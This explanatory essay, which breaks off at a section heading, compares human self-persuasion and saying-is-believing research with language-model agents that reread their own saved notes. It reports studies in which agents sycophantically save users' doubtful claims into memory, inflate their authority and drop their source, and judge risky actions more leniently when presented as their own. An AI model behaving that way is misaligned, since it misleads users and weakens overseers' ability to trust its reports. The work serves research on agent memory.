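# What human self-persuasion, self-perception and life-story research can and cannot tell us about AI agents that read their own notes

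## What is a note-reading agent, and when does a finding about people apply to it?

A note-reading agent is a system built on a language model that saves text it has written, sometimes about itself, and receives that text again in later sessions. In people, self-persuasion is a change in attitudes or values that follows from arguments or accounts they have produced themselves. Social psychologists have studied it since the 1950s, along with several related effects. People who write an essay for a position sometimes come to favour it, speakers who adapt a description to suit a listener may end up believing it, and people who keep diaries or tell their life stories may see themselves differently afterwards. Whether these findings apply to note-reading agents depends on how the agents work and on how much one means by "apply".

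### How an agent comes to read its own writing

A language model takes in text and produces a likely continuation. It does this using its weights, a very large set of numbers that developers set during training and that normally stay the same afterwards. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes the model as a function, f(p) → a, which takes a prompt p, returns an answer a, and keeps nothing of the exchange. Apart from its weights, the model has only its context window, the text it can take into account at one moment. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses a window of 128,000 tokens as its example. A token is a piece of text about four characters long, so this window holds roughly half a million characters. Some current models have windows of a million tokens, but months of work would not fit in those either.

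A chatbot seems to remember the start of a conversation because the software around the model sends the earlier messages back to it, in full or in shortened form, with each new one. Van Duijn and colleagues call this software the harness, and define an agent of this kind as a language model plus a harness. The harness is also what makes notes possible. Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Experience*, a survey of agent memory, describe each action as a draw from a probability distribution:

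*a*ₜ ~ π_θ(*a*ₜ | *I*, *o*ₜ, *m*ₜ)

Here θ is the weights, *I* the standing instructions, *o*ₜ what the agent observes at time *t*, and *m*ₜ any notes the harness has fetched from the store. Since θ and *I* do not change, only *m*ₜ carries information from earlier sessions. The notes arrive as text alongside the instructions, and the model has no memory of writing them.

Claude Code, a programming agent made by Anthropic, works this way. Each session begins with a fresh context window, into which the program loads instructions written by people and notes written by the model. The notes record facts about the user, the state of ongoing work, where to find outside information, and feedback, including corrections and approaches the user has confirmed. Of the notes, the program initially loads only the first 200 lines, or 25 kilobytes, of an index file, and the model opens the longer notes when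 a task seems to call for them. The program deletes old transcripts after a set period but keeps the notes, so a note can outlast the only full record of the conversation behind it. Users can read, edit or delete any of these files.

Some agents also have an identity file, a saved text describing the agent's values, character and limits, which the agent may be allowed to edit. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template*, written for a personal assistant that runs on the user's own machine, includes the line "This file is yours to evolve" and an instruction to tell the user about any change. Under the default instructions reproduced in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), the agent reads its identity file first, then a file about the user, then the daily notes for today and yesterday. In a private chat with its owner, it also reads a file of selected long-term memories.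 Agents in the simulation *MicroVerse* (2026) receive both their original and their current self-description at every turn.

Suppose a coding agent finishes a job for a client in one afternoon, and the client writes back to praise the fast work. The agent saves a note: "I value speed over checking." A week later, in a new session, the harness loads that note for a different job. The new job may be payroll software, and the note doesn't show that the first may have been a demonstration nobody meant to use twice. It also doesn't show that the client never mentioned checking and that the agent added that part itself.

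### Three routes from writing to behaviour

The sentence the agent wrote could affect its later behavior through three routes, and evidence about one does not automatically apply to the others.

The live route operates while the text is still in the context window. Everything the model has written in a session is part of the input for its next word, so in our example the note would still be there alongside the client's message and the details of the job. Long sessions do seem to change models. *ContextEcho* (2026) is a benchmark for persona drift, the loss of a model's usual assistant manner, in long programming sessions. Of 23 models, 17 shifted by 0.30 or more on the benchmark's scale. The transcripts came from another model, however, so the result concerns the effect of a long stretch of text, and how far models drift on their own text remains untested. *ContextEcho* also tested compaction,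 in which a harness replaces the older part of a session with a summary to save room, and this did not undo the session's effect. Across 169 compactions, the average change in drift was −0.03, within the ±0.08 margin that the researchers had set in advance as no real difference.

The note route begins when the harness saves the text and later brings it back without its original context. Luo and colleagues treat this separation as a strength. In what they call reflection, the agent turns the record of one episode into a lesson and stores it as an independent entry, free of the episode's "specific noise". This makes sense if the discarded details are irrelevant, but in the running example they included the one fact a reader would need to judge how far to trust the lesson. Luo and colleagues also note that outdated knowledge tends to fail without visible signs, because it still looks relevant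 to the question at hand. They distinguish reflection from a further stage in which the agent abstracts rules from many similar episodes. In the saved notes, though, a rule drawn from a hundred jobs may look the same as a remark prompted by a single happy client.

The training route puts the text into the weights. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes external memory, such as text records, from internal memory, which includes the weights. A developer might train the next version of a model on first-person text from the current one. A system can also do something similar during use. The method in *RPMem* (2026) turns each session into a small set of weights added to a frozen model and merges successive sessions into a memory of fixed size. There is then no note to reread or delete. Van Duijn and colleagues doubt that retraining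 can usually keep pace with a live conversation, which is one reason agents mostly rely on notes.

The routes differ in how easily people can see a change and reverse it. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, argues that anyone can read an edited self-description and restore the old version. A reviewer can also read stored memories but cannot tell how strongly they will affect later decisions, and a change in the weights shows up only in behaviour. The routes also interact. In Tallam's small test, restoring the original self-description undid only about a third of a shift towards quick, decisive answers, because the notes gathered in the meantime stayed in place.

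The three routes are not so cleanly separated in people. Someone who rereads their diary usually remembers writing it, and writing it has already changed their brain. A human experiment on writing therefore measures something like the combined effect of all three.

### Attitudes, values and conduct

An attitude is a favourable or unfavourable evaluation of something, which researchers usually measure with a rating scale. A value is a broader and more lasting standard that a person or agent applies across many choices. The agent in the example went from approving of one fast delivery, which is an attitude, to "I value speed over checking", which is a value, in a single sentence. An experiment that moves ratings of one topic by a point does not yet show a change in values, in a person or in a model.

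It also matters whether one looks at an agent's stated values, meaning what it says it values, or its enacted values, meaning what its choices and actions show. One could find our coding agent's stated values by asking it to rate the importance of testing, and its enacted values by giving it a job on which the tests take twenty minutes and seeing whether it runs them. The two can differ. *Know It, Act on It* (2026) separately tests whether an agent can recall a user's preference and whether it acts on it. Its example is an agent that remembers a user's pollen allergy but ignores it when planning a spring outing. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a wider "knowing-doing gap", in which a model writes out a correct procedure and then fails to follow it. So an agent whose notes praise careful checking may skip the tests simply because it does not reliably do what it can recite. Anthropic similarly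 warns that the model in Claude Code tries to follow its instruction files but that strict compliance is not guaranteed, especially where the wording is vague.

A further question is whose value this is. Van Duijn and colleagues mention the philosophical view that a notebook its owner reliably consults can count as part of the owner's memory. On that view, the value in the example belongs to the model and its notes together. Without the notes, the model may show no preference for speed, and the client could remove the preference by deleting one line. We can speak of an agent's attitudes and values without taking a position on whether the model experiences anything, as long as the words refer to patterns in its answers and choices.

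### The context effect and the authorship effect

Text in the context window changes what a language model does. Instructions would be useless otherwise. A context effect is a shift in a model's answers caused by the content of the text before it, whoever wrote that text. The authorship effect is the extra shift, if any, that occurs because the text is the reader's own or appears to be. It is the shift after reading one's own text minus the shift after reading the same text by another:

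authorship effect = (*Y*own − *Y*none) − (*Y*other − *Y*none) = *Y*own − *Y*other

*Y* can be any measure of behaviour, such as the share of jobs on which the coding agent skips the tests. In an invented example, the agent skips them on 10% of jobs with no note, 40% with its own note, and 35% with the same sentence from another agent. The total shift is 30 percentage points, of which 25 are a context effect and 5 an authorship effect. Researchers who compared only the first two conditions might attribute all 30 points to self-persuasion.

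Both conditions must use the same words, since a model's own prose may differ from another's in style and quality. Researchers must also decide what makes a text the model's "own". The model may have produced it, a label may attribute it to the model, or it may appear where the model's earlier replies sit in a conversation. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) varied these separately in *Self-Attribution Bias*. They asked models to judge the risk or correctness of an action, presented either in a user's message in a new conversation or as the model's own previous turn. The models were more lenient in the second case, especially when they had actually produced the action. Telling a model that it was the author had little effect by itself.

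Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found that a label alone can change a model's ratings. Ten models rated sets of story elements that they or other models had picked from a common pool, so that prose style could not reveal the source. Under the label "your own selection", the average scores were 4.92 and 4.91 on a seven-point scale, depending on who had really made the choice. Under "another language model" they were 4.50 and 4.48, so the true source made almost no difference. Judging a story is more a matter of taste than judging a code change, which may be why the label alone had more effect here, but neither experiment settles that.

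A note's position in the conversation is probably the weakest clue to who wrote it. Claude Code delivers its instruction file as a user message. If an agent's own notes arrive the same way, they appear where Khullar and colleagues put text that was not the model's own. Only the first-person wording and the file's heading would then mark "I value speed over checking" as the agent's own sentence.

### Three grades of similarity

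There are three degrees of similarity between people and agents. The weakest is that both show the same outcome. A stronger one is that the same conditions strengthen or weaken the effect in both. The strongest is that the same mechanism produces the effect in both.

The running example shows how little the lowest grade proves. Suppose a client praises a human programmer for quick delivery. She writes in her diary that she values speed over checking, rereads the entry a week later, and tests her next program less thoroughly. The agent reads its note and also tests less. The outcome is the same, but the two texts would probably affect other readers differently. A colleague who read the diary probably wouldn't start skipping tests. Another agent that found the sentence in its notes might well do so, and so might the first agent if the client had typed "value speed over checking" as an instruction.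 The programmer may have changed her view of herself, but ordinary instruction-following is enough to explain what the agent did.

A match in conditions is less likely to happen by accident. People generally draw conclusions about themselves more readily from what they chose to do than from what they were made to do. If the agent's shift also shrank when its notes recorded that a manager had forbidden testing, that would support the comparison, because the shift might not have shrunk. The result would still call for caution, because language models learn partly from published psychology. Van Duijn and colleagues note that a model can give the expected answer in a psychological test because it has memorised the test.

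Showing that an agent shares a mechanism with people requires evidence from inside the model. Van Duijn and colleagues distinguish three kinds of evidence: how a model behaves, what information its internal activity encodes, and whether it uses that information, which researchers test by altering the activity and seeing whether the behaviour changes. For agents that act over many steps, they found hardly any evidence of the last two kinds. They also caution against inferring mechanism from test scores. Language models, like children, pass tests of whether they can track another person's false belief, but only after orders of magnitude more language than a child hears, which suggests that the underlying computation differs. Psychologists also still disagree about how self-persuasion works in people. Those who act against their views may change them to relieve discomfort, or may simply infer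 their views from what they did, so an agent could share one of the proposed mechanisms and still not work the way people do.

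## Does describing something to suit a listener change what the speaker believes?

The coding agent in the running example wrote "I value speed over checking" just after a client had praised its speed. People also adjust what they say to suit their listener, and afterwards they sometimes remember the subject the way they described it. This is the saying-is-believing effect, which Higgins and Rholes first demonstrated in 1978. Most later experiments use a version of their procedure.

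### The experiment, step by step

Higgins, Rossignac-Milon and Echterhoff (2021), in *Shared Reality*, describe the usual version of the experiment. Participants learn that they will describe a student called Michael to another student, who knows him and has to pick him out of a group. The experimenter mentions to half of the participants that this listener likes Michael, and to the other half that the listener dislikes him. Participants then read a short essay made up of ambiguous passages about Michael. In one passage, he almost always does what he has decided to do, however long it takes, and rarely changes his mind even when he probably should. A reader could call him either persistent or stubborn.

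The participants write their description without using Michael's name. Those who think the listener likes him tend to call him persistent, and those who think the listener dislikes him tend to call him stubborn. Psychologists call this adjustment audience tuning. Some minutes later, after an unrelated task, the participants write down the original essay as exactly as they can. Two coders, who don't know what each participant heard about the listener, rate the tone of both texts from −5 (extremely negative) to +5 (extremely positive). The recalled essays are slanted in the same direction as the descriptions.

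The recall test measures what people remember of the essay, so a biased answer is a mistake about the evidence and only indirectly a change of belief. Some experiments also measure opinions. Liang, Lin and Souma (2021), in *How Group Perception Affects What People Share and How People Feel*, had 57 Japanese students describe a laptop to a group that had already praised or criticised it. Students who saw the group as a real unit and trusted its judgement tuned their descriptions to suit it, and this tuning moved their own impression of the laptop towards the group's.

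### Why the speaker's reasons matter

Higgins and Rholes first explained the effect by the labels people use. Once someone has written "stubborn", the word guides how they later reconstruct the details. If that were the whole story, the speaker's reason for choosing the word would make no difference. Echterhoff, Higgins and colleagues tested this in 2008 by giving people different reasons. One group did the usual task. The experimenters offered another group money for tuning the description to the listener, and told a further group to entertain themselves by exaggerating. Higgins and colleagues give the average tone of what each group wrote and remembered:

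| Reason for tuning | Description, listener likes Michael | Description, listener dislikes him | Recall, listener likes Michael | Recall, listener dislikes him |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual task | 1.60 | −0.50 | 1.06 | 0.13 |
| Money | 2.60 | −1.60 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Entertainment | 3.80 | −4.60 | 0.68 | 0.66 |

The people who exaggerated for fun tuned their descriptions to suit the listener four times as much as those who did the usual task, but their memories showed no sign of this tuning. If labels alone distorted memory, theirs should have been the most distorted.

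Higgins had already proposed another explanation in 1992, shared reality, which is the experience of having the same thoughts or feelings about something as another person. Echterhoff, Higgins and Levine (2009), in an earlier article also called *Shared Reality*, set four conditions for it. People must believe that they share an inner state, such as a belief or a feeling, and not only outward behaviour. That state must be about something in the world. They must want to share it, either to feel close to the other person or to find out what the thing is really like. They must also feel that they have succeeded in sharing it. If a girl's brother copies her every nod to her favourite song, their behaviour matches, but she will feel that he is mocking her and will not experience a shared reality.

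On this theory, speakers are unsure what Michael is like because the essay about him is ambiguous, and they can settle the question by relying on the view of a listener who knows him. Speakers who do this come to believe their own description. Speakers who call him "stubborn" for money don't have that reason to believe it.

### Which listeners leave a mark

If shared reality drives the effect, the same tuned description should affect the speaker's memory with some listeners but not others. Echterhoff, Higgins and Groll (2005), in *Audience-Tuning Effects on Memory*, found this pattern. In one experiment, speakers' memory leaned towards the listener's opinion only if they learned that the listener had identified the person from their description. In another, speakers addressed either a member of their own group or an outsider, and only the insider's opinion affected their memory. In experiments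 of this kind at German universities, German students also tuned their descriptions for Turkish listeners, but later remembered the essay without the slant. Speakers' trust in the listener, rather than their mood, explained the differences.

Trust here means more than respect for expertise. In another paper titled *Audience-Tuning Effects on Memory*, Echterhoff, Lang and colleagues (2009) asked students to describe an employee either to a student temp or to a member of the company's board. The students tuned their descriptions to both listeners, but only the temp's opinion biased their memory, even though the temp had no special knowledge of personnel matters. *You Are the One I Want to Communicate With!* reports an experiment in which the listener was either a desirable or an undesirable partner. Speakers showed the memory bias only with the desirable partner, but they also tuned only for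 that partner, so the experiment did not test whether tuning for an undesirable one would bias memory.

A listener from another group can influence a speaker's memory by seeming to know more. In *Shared Reality in Intergroup Communication* (2017), Echterhoff, Kopietz and Higgins found that German speakers' memory followed a Turkish listener's opinion when the person described was Turkish, or when three Turkish listeners all agreed. In *Adjusting shared reality*, the same researchers report that speakers' memory also shifts when their connection with the listener changes after the message. The message was already fixed by then, so something other than its wording must have caused the shift.

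In *Shared Reality Effects of Tuning Messages to Multiple Audiences* (Pinelli, Davachi and Higgins, 2022), 151 students at Columbia University described a man called James once for someone who liked him and once for someone who disliked him, in random order. They slanted each description to suit the listener. About ten minutes later they learned that one listener had identified James and the other had failed. Their recall of the essay about James was then more favourable if the listener who liked him had succeeded (an average of 0.66) than if the one who disliked him had (−0.01). Every student had written both descriptions, so the difference came from the feedback about the listeners.

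### Rival explanations

Knowing the listener's opinion in advance might affect how people read the essay. Kopietz, Hellmann and colleagues (2010), in *Shared-Reality Effects on Memory*, therefore told some participants about the listener only after they had read it. The bias still appeared, except among people whom the experimenters had openly ordered to match the listener's attitude. In a second experiment, the researchers gave participants false feedback about their ability to judge others. Only those whom the feedback made unsure of their judgement adjusted their descriptions to suit the listener. These people also became more confident about the person and remembered him in line with what they had written.

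Speakers may also rehearse the details they mention and forget the rest. The 2008 experiments found that rehearsal didn't account for the bias, and neither did accurate retrieval of the essay or confusing one's own description with it. Cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of acting against one's views, is another candidate, but it matters more when people write essays against their own opinion. Higgins and colleagues argue that it fits badly here because it predicts more change after tuning a description for an outsider, and the experiments found less.

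One difficulty for shared reality theory is that the usual experiment does not measure shared reality directly, as Pinelli and colleagues acknowledge. Researchers infer it from the tuned message and the biased memory, which comes close to using the effect as evidence for its own cause. It is also unclear how much the act of describing contributes. In a pilot study of 37 people by Kopietz and colleagues, the tone of a speaker's description accounted for the later bias, but in the two-listener experiment it accounted for none of it. The students in that experiment may have adopted the opinion of whichever listener had turned out to be a good judge of James, which is a sensible way to learn from other people and doesn't require describing him.

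### How large the effect is and how well it replicates

Estimates of the effect vary widely. In the two-listener experiment, the feedback moved recall by 0.67 points on an 11-point scale, or about 0.4 standard deviations. The effect was gone a week later among the 109 students who repeated the recall test. The pilot study by Kopietz and colleagues found an effect of 1.24 standard deviations, but it had only 37 participants.

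*The Influence of Communication Modality on the “Saying-Is-Believing” Effect* (Yin and Liu, 2025) reports an effect at the high end of the range. In the study, 70 Chinese students described one person by typing and another face to face, to a listener who was working with the experimenters. The listener's opinion accounted for 89% of the variance in recall once other factors were set aside (partial η² = 0.89), compared with 5% for Pinelli and colleagues. The recall test came about three minutes after the description, and everyone heard that the listener had succeeded, but these details hardly explain so large a gap.

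Yin and Liu also conclude that typing strengthens the effect of a listener's negative opinion and weakens that of a positive one. After a negative opinion, recall was 2.10 points from neutral online and 0.78 in person. After a positive opinion, it was 1.76 points from neutral online and 3.17 in person. But these figures are distances from neutral in either direction. When negative recall is counted as below neutral and positive recall as above it, the two groups differ by about 3.9 points in both settings. The listener's opinion therefore seems to have mattered about equally online and in person, while both groups recalled the person they described more positively after speaking face to face.

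Researchers have found the effect in Germany, the United States, Japan and China, for descriptions of both people and products. Most of the participants were students, the samples were often small, and many of the papers come from one circle of collaborators. There doesn't seem to be a large preregistered replication across several laboratories. The procedure also relies on deceiving participants, and Pinelli and colleagues excluded 36 who had grown suspicious or did not believe the listeners existed. The effect is probably real, but its typical size is uncertain, and there is little evidence that it lasts.

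### When the description is all that remains

The coding agent's log corresponds to the essay about Michael. Suppose it shows that the agent delivered the work within three hours, ran the quick tests and skipped the slow ones. One could call that efficient or careless, just as one could call Michael persistent or stubborn. The client likes speed, so the agent's note calls the work efficient, and the next session receives the note without the log.

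A human speaker in that position still has some memory of the essay and of why they described it as they did, while the agent has only the note. In the 2008 experiment, people who had tuned their descriptions for money recalled the essay in almost the same tone whichever listener they had addressed (0.29 and 0.30). If a model received only the descriptions from that experiment and was asked what Michael was like, its answers would presumably follow their tone. The exaggerated descriptions, 8.4 points apart, would mislead it most, although they did not change the memories of the people who wrote them.

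A note worded to suit a client should bias the agent's next session equally whether the agent trusts or distrusts that client, provided the words are the same. In people, the bias depends on the speaker's relationship with the listener, but in an agent that reads its own notes, losing the evidence may be enough to cause it. The outcomes would look alike but arise under different conditions, which is only the weakest grade of similarity.

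Trust could still matter earlier, when the agent decides what to save, or later, if the note states for whom it was written. A model that reads "written for a client who wanted quick delivery" has a reason to discount what follows. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, found that current models use this kind of information. They gave four frontier models factual questions along with a claim supporting a wrong answer, and varied who made the claim. The more accurate the source was said to be, the more often the models followed the claim. When the user and a more reliable source each backed a different wrong answer, models that changed their answer mostly sided with the source.

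Shapira and colleagues also told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. This made little difference to how often they adopted the user's mistake. Models seem able to adopt someone's view without the wish to get along with the listener that matters so much in the human experiments. The questions had right answers, though, and flattery is easier when describing an ambiguous person or an afternoon's work.

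### The nearest tests in language models

No published experiment seems to have run the whole saying-is-believing procedure on a language model. The model would describe an ambiguous record to a listener whose opinion it knows, and a later session would see only the description tailored to that listener. The closest work is on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user more than the evidence warrants, and on what happens when that agreement is saved in notes.

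Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, ran 1,600 tasks on sixteen models in two agent programs, including OpenClaw. In each task, a user made a doubtful claim in a first chat. The researchers then wiped the conversation and asked three neutral questions in a new one, so only the agent's notes could carry the claim across. One user insisted that throwing belongings away is never right and favoured a keep-everything method. The agent saved this as a preference, and when someone later asked for a decluttering guide for clients, it advised cataloguing every item.

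Later answers relied on the user's claim in 68.1% of runs in which the agent had saved it, and in 35.6% of runs in which it had not. The agents chose what to save, so part of this gap might reflect claims that were more tempting to begin with, but the gap was still 28.4 points within the same task. Newer models did better overall. With one of the two programs, the failure rate fell from 70.8% for GPT-5.5 to 15.2% for GPT-6 Sol. Even for the latest models, though, the rate was more than twice as high when the agent had saved the claim (40.8%) as when it had not (16.8%).

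The agent also changed the claims when it wrote its notes. In 38.8% of runs, the saved version gave the claim more authority than the user had given it, such as by turning a passing opinion into a settled fact, and in 25.0% it left out where the claim came from. When the agent had agreed to remember or apply the claim, these figures rose to 75.2% and 53.5%. When it had challenged the claim in the first chat, only 21.6% of later chats went wrong. An agent's attitude to its listener may therefore matter most while it is writing its notes.

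Mao and colleagues did not vary how much the agent trusted the user, and the claims they tested came from the user, not from the agent's own descriptions. Their results show that an agent's notes can carry a listener's view into its later work, but they can't show whether the listener matters in the way shared reality theory predicts.

Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, come closer to testing the effect of lost evidence. They wrote conversations in which a user held a mistaken view, then asked a model a related question. The model received either the whole conversation or only the short memories that a commercial memory system had extracted from it. They measured how often the model switched to the user's mistake on questions it had answered correctly with no conversation. On moral dilemmas, GPT-5.2 switched in 5.7% of cases with the whole conversation and in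 18.1% to 41.2% with extracted memories, depending on the memory system. On science questions, the rate never rose above 3.7%.

The worst of these systems, Mem0, mostly kept what the user had said and lost the assistant's replies. Later answers reflected the user's mistake about as often when the assistant had supported it (43.7%) as when the assistant had argued against it (42.1%). The rate fell to 6.9% when the user conceded the mistake, because the retraction came from the user and so reached the memory. Summaries of about the same length that kept both sides of the conversation lowered the rate from 41.0% to 12.8%.

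Lost evidence is probably not the only cause. In a separate comparison, Bensal and colleagues gave models the full conversation. When it was introduced as stored memories, the models adopted the user's moral mistake in 21.4% of cases, compared with 12.6% when the introduction was minimal. Models may give text more weight simply because it is presented as memory. In tests by Shapira and colleagues, models were also especially likely to believe a wrong answer returned by a lookup tool.

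A warning attached to the notes helps only partly. When Bensal and colleagues told the model that its memories might contain opinions or misconceptions, the rate on moral dilemmas fell from 41.0% to 26.5%, still about twice the rate with summaries that kept both sides. A model that knows a note is slanted can discount it, but it cannot recover what the note left out. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) points out that if a memory is saved without its source, anyone who checks it later can inspect only its surface content. *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (2026) proposes tying every stored claim to a verbatim piece of the original record.

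Notes can also become slanted when there is no listener to please. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) reports that when several older models summarised interviews and product reviews, they changed the framing in 14.5% to 34.5% of cases. A direct test of saying-is-believing in agents would therefore need to compare notes written for a client who likes speed and for one who likes care with a note written for nobody in particular.

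The experimenters would also tell the agent that the client was a good or a poor judge of software, and would later load the note with or without the log. They could then count how often the agent runs the slow tests. If agents resembled people, notes written for a poor judge would have little effect on that count. If the notes affect the agent because evidence is missing, equally slanted notes would have the same effect whoever the client was, and loading the log would shrink that effect.

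## Does arguing for a view make the writer hold it?

The students who described Michael had to choose between two readings of an ambiguous essay, and most of them probably had no firm opinion of him beforehand. Arguing for something one opposes is a harder case. A student who thinks tuition fees are too high but writes three paragraphs in favour of raising them already has an opinion, and the text contradicts it. Psychologists call this a counterattitudinal essay. Since the 1950s they have used such essays and speeches to test whether the writer's opinion then moves towards the text. Language models do this kind of writing routinely, since users often ask them to make the case for something.

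### From small rewards to free choice

In 1954 Irving Janis and Bert King asked some students to give a talk in favour of a position, working from an outline, while others listened. The speakers tended to move further towards the position than the listeners did, although both groups encountered much the same arguments, so producing the arguments seems to have had its own effect. People who have to make a convincing case probably look for reasons that convince themselves, and have less time than listeners to think of objections.

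Leon Festinger's 1957 theory of cognitive dissonance explains such changes differently. It holds that people find it unpleasant to have thoughts that contradict each other and try to get rid of the contradiction. In 1959, Festinger and Merrill Carlsmith had participants do a dull task and then tell the next person that it was enjoyable. Participants who received a small payment for this later rated the task as more enjoyable than those who received a much larger one. If rewards taught people to believe what they say, the larger payment should have led to the higher ratings. On Festinger's theory, a large payment is a good enough reason to have lied, but people who were paid very little still face a contradiction between finding the task dull and having said it was fun. They can't change what they said, so they change their opinion of the task.

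Later researchers varied choice instead of reward, as Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*. In the version that became standard, all the students write an essay for a policy they dislike. The experimenter tells one group to write it and reminds the other that they are free to refuse, though nearly everyone writes it anyway. Students who agreed to write the essay cannot attribute it to an instruction, so dissonance theory predicts that their attitudes will move further towards it than the instructed students' attitudes.

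Comparing writers who volunteered with writers who had no choice is a good test because both groups argue the same side of the same topic. If writers changed their views only because their own arguments persuaded them, volunteering would make little difference. The extra change among volunteers is therefore the part that dissonance theory is meant to explain.

Published experiments seemed to show that arguing for a view moves the writer substantially towards it. Psychologists often express such effects as Cohen's *d*, the gap between two group averages divided by the typical spread of scores within the groups. A *d* of 0.2 counts as small and 0.8 as large. Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, put the effect in this kind of experiment at 0.81 and 0.51. In a 1983 experiment by Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper, students wrote in favour of banning alcohol on campus, and the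 effect was 2.40, but there were only ten people in each group.

### The test in 39 laboratories

Vaidis and colleagues ran a much larger version of Croyle and Cooper's experiment, with 4,898 students at 39 laboratories in 19 countries. They registered the design and main analyses before collecting data. Most students wrote about a rise in tuition fees, but two laboratories chose other unpopular ideas, harder exams and 6 a.m. classes.

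Students at nearly all the laboratories rated the policy from 1 to 9 in a survey at least a week beforehand. At the laboratory, they read that a university committee was considering the policy and already had enough arguments against it. Two of the three groups then had up to five minutes to write arguments in favour. The experimenter told one of these groups to begin. Students in the other were told that writing the arguments was completely up to them, then agreed aloud and signed a form. A third group, also free to refuse, suggested other policies for future committees to look into. Then everyone rated the policy again.

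After the planned exclusions, 3,822 students remained, including many who had ignored the essay instructions. Earlier researchers had often dropped students like these, which can remove about a fifth of a group. People with the strongest opinions are the most likely to refuse the instructions and the least likely to change their minds, so dropping them can create an apparent effect where there is none. Vaidis and colleagues kept them in the main analysis, then repeated it without them and got the same pattern.

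| Average | Essay for the policy, free to refuse | Essay for the policy, under instruction | Essay on other policies, free to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt free to decline (1–9) | 6.50 | 4.44 | 6.91 |
| Support for the policy afterwards (1–9) | 2.60 | 2.66 | 2.14 |
| Change since the earlier survey | +1.00 | +0.97 | +0.47 |
| Felt uncomfortable while writing (1–5) | 2.13 | 2.16 | 1.87 |
| Felt conflicted while writing (1–5) | 2.61 | 2.66 | 1.89 |

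As intended, students who were reminded that they could refuse felt much freer than those who were instructed (*d* = 0.77). Yet the two groups' attitudes afterwards were practically the same (*d* = −0.03, 95% CI [−0.10, 0.04]). The sample was more than twice the size the researchers had planned in order to detect an effect of 0.20.

Students who had argued for the policy supported it more afterwards than students who had written about something else (*d* = 0.26), and their attitudes had changed more since the survey (*d* = 0.31). The effect is small but fairly reliable, since the results did not differ significantly between laboratories.

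The effect also falls far short of conversion. The average rating among students who argued for higher fees rose from 1.6 in the survey to about 2.6, on a scale where 5 is neutral, so most of them still clearly opposed the policy. Part of the rise probably has nothing to do with arguing, because ratings also rose by about half a point among students who wrote about other policies. Ratings that start so near the bottom of a scale have little room to move except upwards.

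### What moved the writers

The students who wrote for the policy felt more uncomfortable and more conflicted than those who did not, as dissonance theory predicts. The theory also predicts that this discomfort drives the change in attitude, but the data fit that less well. Among students who were free to refuse, those who felt worse while writing supported the policy less afterwards. When Vaidis and colleagues adjusted for discomfort, the gap in support between the two kinds of essay grew slightly, from 0.46 to 0.51 points. If discomfort had been producing the gap, the adjustment should have narrowed it. But the students reported their feelings after rating the policy, and those who had already come to support it may have remembered the writing as less unpleasant. Vaidis and colleagues did not design the study to settle whether discomfort drives the change, and they are cautious about it.

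Self-persuasion would explain the main results more simply. The students spent several minutes thinking of reasons for a policy they had mostly thought of reasons against, and this works the same way for someone told to write the essay. Vaidis and colleagues accept that they cannot rule this out, but point out that it does not explain the students' discomfort. Daryl Bem's rival theory, that people calmly infer their attitudes from what they have done, does not explain it either. Still, a person could feel uncomfortable about an essay and change their mind for some other reason.

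The experiment also had no group that read another student's arguments for the policy, so the difference of 0.26 is the effect of writing an essay compared with no essay on the subject. In language-model terms, it mixes the context effect with the authorship effect. Janis and King's comparison of speakers with listeners came closer to separating the two.

### Did the students under instruction feel free?

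Dissonance researchers Eddie Harmon-Jones and Cindy Harmon-Jones objected that the instructed students were not under much pressure. The students' average rating of 4.44 is close to the middle of the scale. If they felt fairly free, they may have felt dissonance too, which would explain why both essay groups changed. Consent forms now stress that participation is voluntary, which may make it hard to create a group that feels it has no choice.

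Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) answered this for the replication team in *When Replication Fails*. They collected 61 earlier studies that reported how free the participants felt. The instructed groups in those studies mostly felt less free than the instructed group in the replication. In nine studies they felt freer, yet those researchers still interpreted their results as support for the theory.

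In *From the illusion of choice to actual control*, Pauer, Linne and Erb (2024) re-analysed the data by how free students reported feeling, rather than by which group they had been in. Among students who had written for the policy, attitudes moved towards the essay's position only in those who reported high freedom. Pauer and colleagues see this as evidence that choice matters after all, provided that people experience it.

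The weakness of this analysis is that the students' feelings of freedom were not randomly assigned. Sleegers and colleagues point out that a student with very strong opinions about fees may both feel more coerced by the essay and be less likely to change their view. Feeling free and changing one's attitude would then go together without one causing the other. Among students who wrote about other policies, those who felt freer tended to change less, and Sleegers and colleagues found it hard to see why dissonance theory would predict this.

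The randomized reminder also provides evidence against the re-analysis. It raised the average feeling of freedom by two points on a nine-point scale. If attitudes rose steadily with felt freedom, an increase that large should have changed them at least slightly, but it didn't. The theory could still hold if attitudes depend only on whether felt freedom passes some threshold, and most of the students under instruction had already passed it. The Harmon-Joneses argue something close to this. Testing it would require a group that feels no freedom at all, which an ethics committee might not allow.

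Other objections concerned the masks that students wore during the pandemic, the length of the essays and a short unrelated task at the start. Sleegers and colleagues replied that if a few minutes of another task could abolish dissonance, dissonance would rarely occur in daily life, where people are almost always in the middle of something. They also found that 104 earlier studies using choice and an essay had a median of 13.5 people per condition, and that none of the researchers had registered their plans in advance. Detecting an effect of typical size for social psychology would take about 86 people per condition, which no earlier study had.

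The debate has continued. In 2025 Eddie Harmon-Jones and colleagues published recommendations titled "Valid Replications Require Valid Methods", and a critic on the blog Replication Index asked whether the original studies should have to meet the same standard. On the present evidence, writing against one's opinion changes it a little, and those who say that free choice increases the change now bear the burden of proof.

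### When software suggests the words

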